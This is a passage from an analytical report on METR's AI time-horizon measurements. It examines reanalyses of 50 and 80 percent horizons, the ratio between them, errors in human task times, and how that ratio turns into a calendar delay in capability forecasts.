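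Moss's model also let tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones, which may account for the rest. Barry pointed out that such a model has to average over that variation too. On a task that separates agents poorly, even a strong agent's success rate stays close to 50 percent. If many tasks are like this, the average reaches 80 percent only at very short lengths.

Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model estimates each task's difficulty and then averages over the spread explicitly, as Moss recommended. At 80 percent, its curves for the strongest agents nearly coincide with the plain logistic's. They would be far apart if leaving out the averaging step caused a tenfold error.

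### Why Barry's horizons were twice as long

Barry had already built a Bayesian model similar to Moss's, with the same marginal definition of the horizon. Barry's 80 percent horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were shorter than METR's.

Barry's best guess was that the reason lay in how they treated tasks that no one had successfully completed under timed conditions. For 29 percent of the January 2026 suite, METR has no usable human times and relies on expert estimates. Moss used one spread for all tasks, so errors in those estimates counted as differences in difficulty and lowered the marginal horizon. Barry modeled timed and estimated tasks separately and calculated horizons only for the timed ones.

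Errors in estimated task lengths could account for a large part of the spread. In a March 2026 note, Barry put one standard deviation of this error at a factor of about 2.9. If the errors are unrelated to difficulty, removing them reduces Moss's spread from a factor of 4.7 to about 3.1 for tasks with estimated lengths. The reduction is smaller for tasks that several people completed, because their lengths are more accurate.

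This accounted for only part of the doubling. Barry's 50 percent horizons were often somewhat longer than METR's, which Barry attributed partly to the selection of data. Most of the results were within METR's uncertainty.

Kwa replied to Moss that METR's 80 percent horizon should be corrected for errors in human times but not for real differences in difficulty. Correcting for the errors would lengthen it to the true marginal horizon. Correcting for the differences as well would lengthen it further, to the typical horizon, which is too optimistic for a task picked at random.

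### How far off the 80 percent horizons could be

The open question now is whether METR's 80 percent horizons are too short, and by how much. In a March note, Barry suggested raising them by perhaps 20 percent to correct for errors in human times, though anything from no change to 50 percent was plausible. Other reasonable curves raised them by up to 100 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gave about 70 minutes. After a correction for errors in human times, five methods gave between 74 and 90 minutes, or between 61 and 71 when Barry left out the public tasks. These estimates are much closer to METR's figure than to Moss's.

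No one has directly tested Barry's explanation for the gap between the two Bayesian models. Korenblit, a data science student, extended Moss's model to account for errors in human times. Increasing the assumed error in estimated task lengths to match a figure from Barry changed little, but Korenblit didn't publish new 80 percent horizons. Moss thinks any such result will depend heavily on the modeler's prior assumptions, because METR's main public data give only one combined human time for each task.

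The shape of the curve adds to the uncertainty. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa called the 80 percent horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The whole curve has a single slope, so an agent that improves on tasks much longer than its 50 percent horizon can end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon. Kwa recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one, but METR had too few.

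If horizons double every 3.6 months, 80 percent horizons twice as long as METR's would bring an 80 percent date forward by 3.6 months. Moss's tenfold correction would have delayed that date by a year.

Differences between tasks can matter as much as this dispute when the forecaster knows something about the step besides its length. A step one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 3.1 to 4.7 times as long, depending on how much of Moss's spread is error. At either threshold, the trend reaches that step six to eight months later than an average task of the same length.

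## The ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons

An agent's horizon ratio is its 50 percent horizon divided by its 80 percent horizon. Forecasters can use it to convert a trend in 50 percent horizons, METR's headline figure, into a trend in 80 percent horizons. Published figures for models released since 2025 give ratios from about 4 to nearly 14. Most of that spread comes from how METR estimates the slope of success rate against task length, and a ratio of about 5 fits the evidence best.

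### From slope to ratio

An agent's log-odds of success are 0 at its 50 percent horizon and ln 4, or 1.39, at its 80 percent horizon. Each halving of human time raises the log-odds by the slope. Getting from one horizon to the other therefore takes ln 4 ÷ slope halvings, and

horizon ratio = 2^(ln 4 ÷ slope)

With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, task length must halve 2.31 times for the success rate to rise from 50 to 80 percent, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^2.31, or 5.0, times the 80 percent horizon. This ratio depends only on the slope, so two agents with the same slope have the same ratio even if one has a 50 percent horizon of a minute and the other a week.

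Putting the same 0.6 into the natural-log formula in Barry's note for METR would give a ratio of 10 instead of 5. This mistake is easy to miss because METR's published 50 and 80 percent horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 also differ by a factor of 10.

The ratio is very sensitive to the slope when the slope is shallow:

| Slope per doubling | Halvings from 50% to 80% | Horizon ratio | 80% horizon if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
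|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.73 | 3.3 | 3 h 37 min |
| 0.7 | 1.98 | 3.9 | 3 h 2 min |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 5.0 | 2 h 25 min |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 6.8 | 1 h 45 min |
| 0.4 | 3.47 | 11 | 1 h 5 min |
| 0.3 | 4.62 | 25 | 29 min |

Lowering the slope from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 0.6 to the ratio, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 adds more than 4. Slightly flattening an agent's fitted curve can therefore double its ratio.

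### Published horizons at both thresholds

The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Kwa and colleagues. In August 2025, tdo (2025) collected METR's figures for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, along with the 80 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4, in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The 50 percent horizon of Opus 4 comes from METR (2026), which compares the two task suites and also gives the 50 percent horizons of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the newer one. In the exchange with Moss, Kwa gave METR's 80 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 as 42 minutes. The three oldest models are included to show the January 2026 suite's results for weak agents.

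| Model | Released | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | March 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | March 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | March 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | March 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | January 2026 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 |
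| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | January 2026 | 3.6 min | 34 s | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 4 min | 29 s | about 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | February 2026 | January 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | February 2026 | January 2026 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

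Ratios from different suites shouldn't be compared, because changing the tasks can change every agent's slope. The January figures, except for the last row, also date from before METR removed the penalty that flattened its curves. That correction alone lowered the ratio for Opus 4.6 from 13.8 to 10.3.

The ratio is of little use for models newer than Opus 4.6. Given METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours, which came with Claude Mythos Preview, a 50 percent horizon in that range is too uncertain to give a reliable ratio. Faisal gives only one length for GPT-6 Astra on the November 2026 suite, about a working week. If that is a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the 80 percent horizon would be eight hours at a ratio of 5 and four hours at a ratio of 10.

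The choice of horizon can change whether a forecast looks right. A commenter in tdo's thread compared GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes with a chart from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The scenario's faster curve reached an 80 percent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and the commenter doubted that any model would get there that year. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50 percent horizon of over five hours, which would have beaten the curve, but its 80 percent horizon was 42 minutes, nearly six times too short.

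### Two ratios for Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 has the highest ratio in the table and is also the model for which the choice of fit matters most. With its own slope, it had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 10.3. With one slope for all models, which predicted left-out results better, the horizons were about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. These are uncorrected values, worked back from Barry's note, which lists the horizons after a correction for errors in human times and the percentage change the correction made.

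Those ratios correspond to slopes of 0.41 and 0.58 per doubling. They look like descriptions of two different agents, but the success rates they imply are close over most of the suite:

| Human time | Success rate, own slope | Success rate, shared slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.5% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |

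The curves cross at about three and a half hours. From one minute to eight hours they are never more than about five percentage points apart, a difference that is hard to detect with 228 tasks. The gap is wider at 16 hours, where the suite has few tasks and most of their lengths are estimates.

The curves cross between the two horizons, so the flatter one has a longer 50 percent horizon and a shorter 80 percent horizon, each by a factor of about 1.4. These differences multiply when the 50 percent horizon is divided by the 80 percent horizon, which makes the flatter curve's ratio about twice as large. When an error in the slope tilts the curve in this way, the ratio is less reliable than either horizon.

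Much of the tilt in Opus 4.6's own curve comes from tasks much shorter than either horizon. When Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the ratio fell from 10.3 to less than 4.5, so failures on these short tasks account for more than half of the published ratio. Those failures are real, and they matter to anyone who needs an agent to be reliable on short tasks. But they are very weak evidence of how much harder an eight-hour task is than a one-hour task, which is what a forecaster would use the ratio to estimate.

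### How errors in human times stretch the ratio

The ratio also depends on how accurately METR knows the tasks' lengths. An agent with a true 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has a true 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes. Suppose that every length on METR's list is wrong by a factor of three, half of them too long and half too short. Half of the tasks listed at 12 minutes then really take 4 minutes, and the other half take 36. The agent completes 91 percent of the 4-minute tasks and 61 percent of the 36-minute tasks, an average of 76 percent. Its success rate reaches 80 percent only for tasks listed at just under 9 minutes.

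Half of the tasks listed at 60 minutes really take 20 minutes, and the agent succeeds at 72 percent of them. The other half take three hours, and it succeeds at 28 percent. These rates average to 50 percent, so the errors cancel out and the 50 percent horizon stays at 60 minutes. Above 50 percent, the agent's success rate has less room to rise than to fall, so it loses more on tasks that are longer than listed than it gains on tasks that are shorter. The 80 percent horizon therefore shrinks by a quarter, and the ratio rises from 5 to 6.7.

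A factor of three is close to Barry's estimate for tasks that METR could not time, where one standard deviation of error is a factor of 2.9. For a single successful timed attempt it is 2.2, and the geometric mean of four such attempts reduces it to about 1.5. Errors of a factor of 1.5 would barely change the ratio. Most of the distortion comes from the untimed tasks, which include most of the tasks of eight hours or more.

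That concentration at the long end also distorts the strongest agents' ratios in a second way. The longest listed task lengths are probably too long on average, which raises the 50 percent horizon of any agent that completes many of those tasks. In Barry's results, errors in human times shortened 80 percent horizons for models of all ages but had no substantial effect on 50 percent horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The errors therefore increased older agents' ratios only by shortening their 80 percent horizons, while for the newest agents they also lengthened the 50 percent horizons.

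One of Barry's approaches suggested cutting the 50 percent horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, with a plausible range from zero to 60 percent. Barry also suggested raising 80 percent horizons by 20 percent. Together, these changes would reduce a ratio of 10 to about 6.

For Opus 4.6, Barry applied the correction for these errors to several curves, on all the tasks and on the private ones alone. Dividing the horizons gives these ratios:

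| Curve | All tasks, before correction | All tasks, after | Private tasks, before correction | Private tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 10.3 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 8.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Weibull | 9.9 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Before the correction, the three curves fitted to Opus 4.6 alone have ratios between 7 and 10, well above the shared slope's. Afterward, all eight ratios are between 4.4 and 6.0. The correction is rough, but the shared slope gives nearly the same ratio using other models' results instead of an assumption about errors.

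In the last row, the correction lowered both shared-slope horizons by the same percentage, so their ratio did not change. This is odd, because errors in human times should flatten a shared curve too. Barry noted that the errors affected this fit less but did not explain why. If the correction missed some flattening in this fit, the true ratio is somewhat below 5.

Some errors don't change the ratio. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as the people a forecaster has in mind, both horizons would be twice as long as they should be, and the ratio would still be right. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered doesn't change the ratio either, as long as it affects short and long tasks equally. But if METR used stronger people for harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the short ones, and both the slope and the ratio would be wrong. ErnestScribbler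 raised this possibility but lacked the data to test it.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises over almost four doublings. Shortening tasks within that range therefore raises an agent's success rate only slightly. If the rate has to rise from 50 to 80 percent there, the agent's 80 percent horizon will be much further below its 50 percent horizon than the formula predicts.

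For a rough calculation, suppose the slope is 0.6 everywhere except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is a quarter of that, 0.15. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 15 minutes needs to gain 1.39 in log-odds. Shortening the task from 15 minutes to 2 minutes is 2.9 halvings, which at 0.15 each yields only 0.44. The other 0.95 has to come from tasks shorter than 2 minutes, at 0.6 per halving, and that takes another 1.6 halvings. The 80 percent horizon is 40 seconds and the ratio is about 22. The same calculation for other agents gives:

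| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12 seconds | 5 |
| 15 minutes | 40 seconds | 22 |
| 1 hour | 1 min 35 s | 38 |
| 2 hours | 13 minutes | 9 |
| 4 hours | 48 minutes | 5 |

The ratio is highest for the agent with a one-hour horizon, because the entire flat stretch lies between its 50 and 80 percent horizons. It returns to 5 once the 80 percent horizon has passed 30 minutes. The real slope changes more gradually than in this calculation, so the true ratios probably rose less, but they should still have risen and then fallen as agents improved.

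METR's published ratios can't show such a peak. METR fits a logistic curve, which has only one slope, so the flat stretch affects the fit at all task lengths. An agent with a horizon of a few minutes should have a shallower fitted slope, because many of the tasks it passes only some of the time are in that stretch. This may partly explain why the two GPT-4 models and Claude 3 Opus have ratios of 6 to 8 in the table of published horizons, though the old penalty also flattened their curves.

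The flat stretch also makes the 80 percent horizons of 2025 less informative than they look. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 all had 80 percent horizons between 15 and 25 minutes. With a slope of 0.15, a model with a 25-minute horizon succeeds less than two percentage points more often on tasks of a given length than one with a 15-minute horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the difference would be about seven points. A few lucky or unlucky runs could therefore have changed GPT-5's 80 percent horizon a lot, and with it the ratio of 5.5 between its 50 and 80 percent horizons.

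For agents at the level of Opus 4.6 and above, both horizons are longer than 30 minutes, so the problem disappears, at least on the January suite. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could come back. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily on tasks longer than the 30 hours METR had covered. Another flat stretch there would inflate the ratio for any agent whose two horizons fell on opposite sides of it, and a steep stretch would shrink the ratio. A check of the fit that assumes a straight line would not detect either.

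### Whether the ratio is rising

If the published figures are taken at face value, the ratio is rising. On the March 2025 suite it went from 3.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 for GPT-5 in six months, and on the January 2026 suite from 7.6 for Opus 4.5 to 13.8 for Opus 4.6 in under three. If this were a real trend, agents would be getting better at long tasks faster than they were becoming reliable on short ones, and 80 percent horizons would fall further behind 50 percent horizons.

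The first of these increases looks small over a longer period. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a 50 percent horizon of 36 seconds and an 80 percent horizon of 10 seconds on the March 2025 suite, a ratio of 3.6. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of nearly 230, while the ratio grew by a factor of 1.5. METR calls the trends at the two thresholds "very similar" on its results page.

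The published intervals are also wide enough to allow a constant ratio. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Dividing that interval by the model's 80 percent horizon of 42 minutes gives ratios of 4 to 17. For Opus 4.6, the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra quotes gives 4.5 to 57, and the same division for GPT-5 gives about 3 to 11. All three ranges include a ratio of 5. This is a lenient test, because much of the uncertainty in a horizon comes from which tasks are in the suite, and an easier set of tasks would lengthen both horizons without changing the ratio.

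The second increase is larger, and the penalty, the overestimated long tasks and the failures on easy tasks explain it better than random noise does. All three raise a strong agent's ratio, and their effect grows as the agent nears the top of the suite. A series of steadily improving models would therefore show a rising ratio under METR's standard fit even if their true slopes never changed. Opus 4.6 had the highest 50 percent horizon when Barry wrote, and it also shows the most convincing drop in ratio, from 13.8 to about 5 or 6, once these effects are removed.

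The evidence for a constant ratio could miss a change in the newest agents. The shared slope scored better on average across all the agents, 20 in Barry's note and 26 in Nguyen and Fithian's paper. If only the latest one or two had flatter curves, separate slopes would improve the score for those agents but add noise for the others, so the shared slope could still score better overall. Opus 4.6 gives some evidence of such a change. Its ratio falls from 10.3 to 8.4 when the public tasks are left out, including the long RE-Bench problems on which it did well. An agent that is especially good at long optimization problems does have a flatter curve on a suite that contains them. Whether it also has one on a forecaster's scenario step depends on what the step involves.

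The evidence on the 80 percent horizon itself favors the shared slope more clearly. Nguyen and Fithian scored the horizons directly, with a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the 80 percent horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. A horizon that is too long adds large penalties for failures, and one that is too short adds many small penalties for successes, so the total is lowest at the length where the success rate is actually 80 percent. The shared slope scored better than separate slopes under all three ways of weighting the tasks.

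A forecaster who has only a 50 percent horizon should therefore divide it by about 5 to estimate the 80 percent horizon, with 4 to 6 as a reasonable range for software tasks. A 50 percent horizon of 40 hours then gives an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours, with a range of 6 hours 40 minutes to 10 hours. Because this range spans less than one doubling, it moves an 80 percent date by less than one doubling time. The estimate assumes that the slope on the much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 suite is close to the slope on the older ones. If the ratio measured on that suite is again near 10, forecasters should first check how many of the agent's failures were on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

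## Turning the ratio into a calendar offset

To put a date on a scenario step, a forecaster needs to convert the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons into months. The calendar offset is the time between the trend reaching a given task length at 50 percent success and reaching the same length at 80 percent. If horizons double at a steady rate and the ratio stays constant, the offset is the same for every task length. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a ratio of 5, it is a little over eight months.

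### The rule

Suppose the best agents' 50 percent horizon has just reached 40 hours and their 80 percent horizon is 8 hours. The 80 percent horizon has to grow fivefold to reach 40 hours. Because the ratio is fixed, this happens when the 50 percent horizon has also grown fivefold, to 200 hours. Growing fivefold takes log₂ 5, or 2.32, doublings, which at 3.6 months each is 8.4 months. With D for the doubling time and r for the ratio,

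calendar offset = D × log₂ r

The offset doesn't depend on the length of the task. Whether the task takes a person four minutes or four months, the 80 percent horizon is one fifth of that length when the 50 percent horizon reaches it, and still has to grow fivefold. On METR's chart, the 80 percent line is therefore the 50 percent line moved later by the offset.

The number of doublings between the two horizons, log₂ r, is also the log-odds at the higher threshold divided by the slope. For a threshold p, the rule becomes

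calendar offset = D × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ slope

This second form shows how the success rate on a single task changes as agents improve. Each doubling of the horizon raises the log-odds of success on every task by the slope, so the log-odds rise each month by the slope divided by the doubling time, D. With a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 0.17 a month. If the best agents complete a task 50 percent of the time today, they will complete it 62 percent of the time in three months, 73 percent in six, and 80 percent in just over eight. They passed 20 percent just over eight months ago, so the rise from 20 to 80 percent takes nearly 17 months.

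The table gives the offset in months for three ratios and the three main estimates of the doubling time since March 2025:

| Doubling time | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14.0 | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| 4 months | 8.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 | 8.4 | 12.0 |

Faster progress shortens the delay even when the ratio stays the same. With a ratio of 5, a forecaster using the early 2025 doubling time would have added 16 months to a 50 percent date, and one using the latest figure would add about half that. Faster progress also reduces the effect of errors in the ratio. Doubling the ratio adds exactly one doubling time, so using 10 when the correct ratio is 5 would have made the date seven months too late in early 2025 and would make it 3.6 months too late now.

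One-hour tasks allow a rough check against actual releases. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, according to Kwa and colleagues. Just under a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, which is a quarter of a doubling longer. Subtracting a month for that difference puts the delay between 50 and 80 percent success at a little over ten months, close to the ten months implied by a doubling time of 131 days and a ratio of 5. The match is partly luck, because the two horizons come from different task suites and a model released in between may have reached 80 percent on one-hour tasks first. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon is 96 minutes, and the delay is between eight and nine months.

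### Moss's crossing dates

Moss estimated when the trend would reach tasks of one month and of 125 years, at the 50 and 80 percent thresholds and for several shapes of growth. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures Project uses it in its forecasts of an automated coder. Under steady growth, horizons double every 4.3 months. The other two curves in the table, a quadratic and a power law, accelerate. The last two columns give the number of months from the 50 percent date to the 80 percent date. The typical figure is for a task of average difficulty, and the marginal figure is for a task picked at random.

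| Growth | Task length | 50% date | Delay, typical | Delay, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 month | September 2028 | 5 | 25 |
| Steady | 125 years | July 2032 | 5 | 25 |
| Quadratic | 1 month | November 2027 | 3 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 125 years | December 2029 | 2 | 12 |
| Power law | 1 month | January 2028 | 3 | 17 |
| Power law | 125 years | June 2030 | 3 | 15 |

Under steady growth the delay is the same for both tasks, although one is 1,500 times as long as the other. The marginal delay is 20 months longer than the typical one. That is 4.65 doublings, or a factor of 25 in task length, which is close to the factor of 26 between Moss's two 80 percent horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about future agents, because Moss's steady model assumes the conditions under which the rule holds.

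The 25-month delay is too long to use in a forecast. At 4.3 months per doubling, it implies a ratio of 56 between the 50 and 80 percent horizons, far above any ratio METR has published. That ratio also depends on the marginal horizons that Kwa and Barry disputed. With a ratio of 5, the same doubling time gives a delay of ten months.

Moss wrote that moving from typical to marginal horizons changes the dates by no more than about a year, because it is "just a level-shift". That is roughly right for the two accelerating curves, where the change is 10 to 14 months, but with steady doubling it is 20 months. The same shift in task length takes less time to make up when horizons are growing faster.

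### When growth speeds up or slows down

The offset depends on how fast horizons double between the 50 percent date and the 80 percent date. When both dates are far in the future, today's doubling time gives the right delay only if it still holds then. In Moss's quadratic model, the 50 percent horizon grows from one month to 125 years in 25 months, an average of 2.4 months per doubling. The steady model takes 46 months. This faster doubling is why the quadratic model's marginal delay is 14 months for the one-month task instead of 25, and why it falls to 12 months for the 125-year task.

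The offset has already shrunk as the doubling time has fallen. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. With a ratio of 5, those figures give offsets of 16, 14 and 10 months.

Some forecasters expect much stronger acceleration. In its January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR described the argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI able to do any human task would have an infinite horizon. Suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The offset is then 7.8 months for a task that the trend is reaching at 50 percent now, and 2.7 months for a task ten doublings longer. The doubling times add up to three years, after which the horizon is infinite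 at every threshold and the offset is zero.

For a distant date, the assumed acceleration in growth matters more than the threshold. According to the METR note, varying this assumption in the AI Futures Project's model moves the arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050. Past data do little to show which assumption is right. The curves Moss tried, including one that levels off before reaching one-month tasks, fitted the January 2026 data about equally well. Kwa replied that steady doubling or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit better if the data included models going back to 2019, but when Moss added the older models, the curves still fitted about equally well.

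A slowdown lengthens the offset. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, measured a doubling time of about 3.5 months and included a scenario in which it returned to seven months by the end of the year. Its author expected progress to slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. If the slowdown comes four months after the trend reaches a task at 50 percent, and the ratio is 5, agents have by then made 1.14 of the 2.32 doublings they need. At seven months each, the remaining doublings take another eight months, so the offset is about 12 months instead of 8. The doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

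If growth stopped, the 80 percent date might never come. Agents whose 50 percent horizon levelled off at 100 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 20 hours. They would complete a 40-hour task more often than not, but their success rate on it would never reach 80 percent.

The doubling time may also differ between kinds of work. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research organization Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, in which models have no outside tools, though with only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If horizons for some other kind of work still double every seven months, a ratio of 5 means a wait of 16 months for that work, compared with eight for software.

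### When the two lines have different doubling times

The 50 and 80 percent lines are parallel only if r, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon, is constant. If r changes, the rule still works with the value of r on the later of the two dates. On the day the 80 percent horizon reaches 40 hours, the 50 percent horizon is r times 40 hours, so it has doubled log₂ r times since it passed 40 hours.

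Suppose the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months, while the ratio rises steadily from 5 to 10 over two years. The 50 percent horizon doubles 6.7 times in those two years. The ratio doubles once, so the 80 percent horizon doubles only 5.7 times, or once every 4.2 months. The table gives the dates in months from today:

| Task length | 50% date | 80% date, ratio stays at 5 | 80% date, ratio rises | Ratio on that date |
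|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 1 month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 15.8 | 18.6 | 8.6 |
| 2 months (334 hours) | 11.0 | 19.4 | 22.8 | 9.7 |

The offset now depends on the task, growing from 9.8 months for the 40-hour task to 11.8 months for the two-month task. A forecaster who assumed a constant ratio of 5 would date the one-month task nearly three months too early. Using today's ratio therefore causes a fairly small error over two years, even when the ratio doubles.

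Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* debated whether such a drift had begun. One noted that the horizons at the two thresholds had previously moved "in lockstep", but that progress on the 80 percent chart had slowed after OpenAI's o3. Another pointed out that on the 80 percent chart, Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50 percent horizon had drawn much attention, lay almost exactly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. That could mean the ratio was rising, or that noise had inflated the latest 50 percent horizons. A commenter reported that some METR staff favored the noise explanation, and not only for Opus 4.6.

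In Barry's note for METR, other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizon of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. If a single curve did both, it would cut the ratio to about a third, a larger change than the drift from 5 to 10 in the example. A forecaster should therefore extend a rising ratio only if the rise appears under several ways of fitting the curve.

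The lines also diverge if the threshold depends on task length. People fail long tasks more often than short ones, so the success rate an agent needs to match them falls as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, measured the longest tasks on which models were at least as reliable as METR's human contractors. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. The post estimated that human-level horizons would arrive in roughly 2026 to 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

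The difference in speed follows from the shapes of the two success curves. If models keep the same slope as they improve, a horizon that grows 3.6 times as fast implies that the human curve is about 72 percent as steep as the models' curve. Because the slopes are so similar, a slight shift in either curve moves their crossing point a long way. METR also says that its contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the human curve may be too low. There is no fixed offset to add for a step that only has to match human reliability. At task lengths where people succeed less than half the time, agents would match them before reaching 50 percent.

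### When models arrive in jumps

The trend line rises smoothly, but horizons rise only when a company releases a better model. Cotra compared two models released 2.5 months apart, Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50 percent horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, with one of about 12 hours. That is an increase of 1.26 doublings, roughly twice what a four-month doubling time would predict. With a slope of 0.6, the success rate on a task that Opus 4.5 completed half the time would rise to 68 percent with Opus 4.6. Another jump of the same size would raise it to 82 percent, so it would pass the higher threshold in two releases.

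Even when every release lengthens the horizon by the same factor, the delay for a given task is a whole number of release intervals. Suppose a new leading model comes out every 2.5 months and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on average. Each release then adds 0.69 doublings. A ratio of 5 requires 2.32 doublings, or between three and four releases. The delay is therefore 7.5 months for some tasks and 10 months for others, depending on how far the first model to reach 50 percent exceeds it. The average over many tasks is still 8.4 months.

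METR's chart can make jumps look larger than they were, because METR doesn't measure every leading model. As of May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, among others, and it warned that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. The first model shown passing a threshold may therefore have come out later than the first model able to pass it. A missing model can lengthen the measured offset if it would have been the first to pass at 80 percent success, or shorten it if it would have been the first at 50 percent.

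### How errors in human times affect the offset

The offset between the 50 and 80 percent dates is more certain than either date. In the LessWrong reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human times of a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months per doubling moves a date by more than four months. But if the error affects short and long tasks equally, it moves both dates together and leaves the offset unchanged. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent in that reanalysis, and even a 10 percent change would alter an offset of 8.4 months by less than a month.

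ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors worked on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time by more. Suppose that because of it, each doubling of task length in METR's list is really 1.25 doublings. A measured doubling time of 4 months would then really be 3.2 months, and a measured ratio of 5 would really be 7.5. The offset is 9.3 months either way, because the delay for a given task depends only on when agents pass 50 and 80 percent on it, and relabeling the task's length changes neither date. The bias would still affect the forecast dates, because a forecaster has to place the step on METR's scale.

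Random errors in human times don't cancel like this, because they raise the measured ratio but barely change the doubling time. In the earlier example, where they raised the ratio from 5 to 6.7, the calculated offset would be 1.5 months too long.

The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes also distorts the ratio more than it distorts the offset. Nguyen and Fithian estimated one ability score for each AI, on the log-odds scale, separately from the relation between human time and difficulty. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, so ability has risen about as steadily as METR's trend line. If the log-odds of success rise at a steady rate, going from 50 to 80 percent takes the same amount of calendar time on any task, including tasks in the flat stretch.

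The rough curve used earlier has a slope of 0.15 between 2 and 30 minutes and 0.6 elsewhere. If agents gain 0.15 in log-odds each month, their horizon doubles every four months outside the flat stretch. A 15-minute task, like any other, takes 9.2 months to go from 50 to 80 percent. By then the 50 percent horizon is about two hours, or 8.3 times the 80 percent horizon. Putting that ratio and a doubling time of four months into the first form of the rule gives 12.2 months, which is three months too long because the 50 percent horizon took only one month, not four, to double from 15 minutes to 30. A flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, which Nguyen and Fithian consider possible, would cause the same kind of error. Forecasters can avoid it by using the gain in log-odds per month directly.

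For the same reason, the doubling time and the ratio should come from the same task suite. The 8.4-month offset combines a doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 suite with a ratio based mainly on the January suite. Using the January suite for both, with its doubling time of 131 days, gives ten months. A forecaster relying on the January ratio should therefore allow eight to ten months between the dates when AI reaches 50 and 80 percent success on a software task.

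## Reading horizons at 90, 95 and 99 percent

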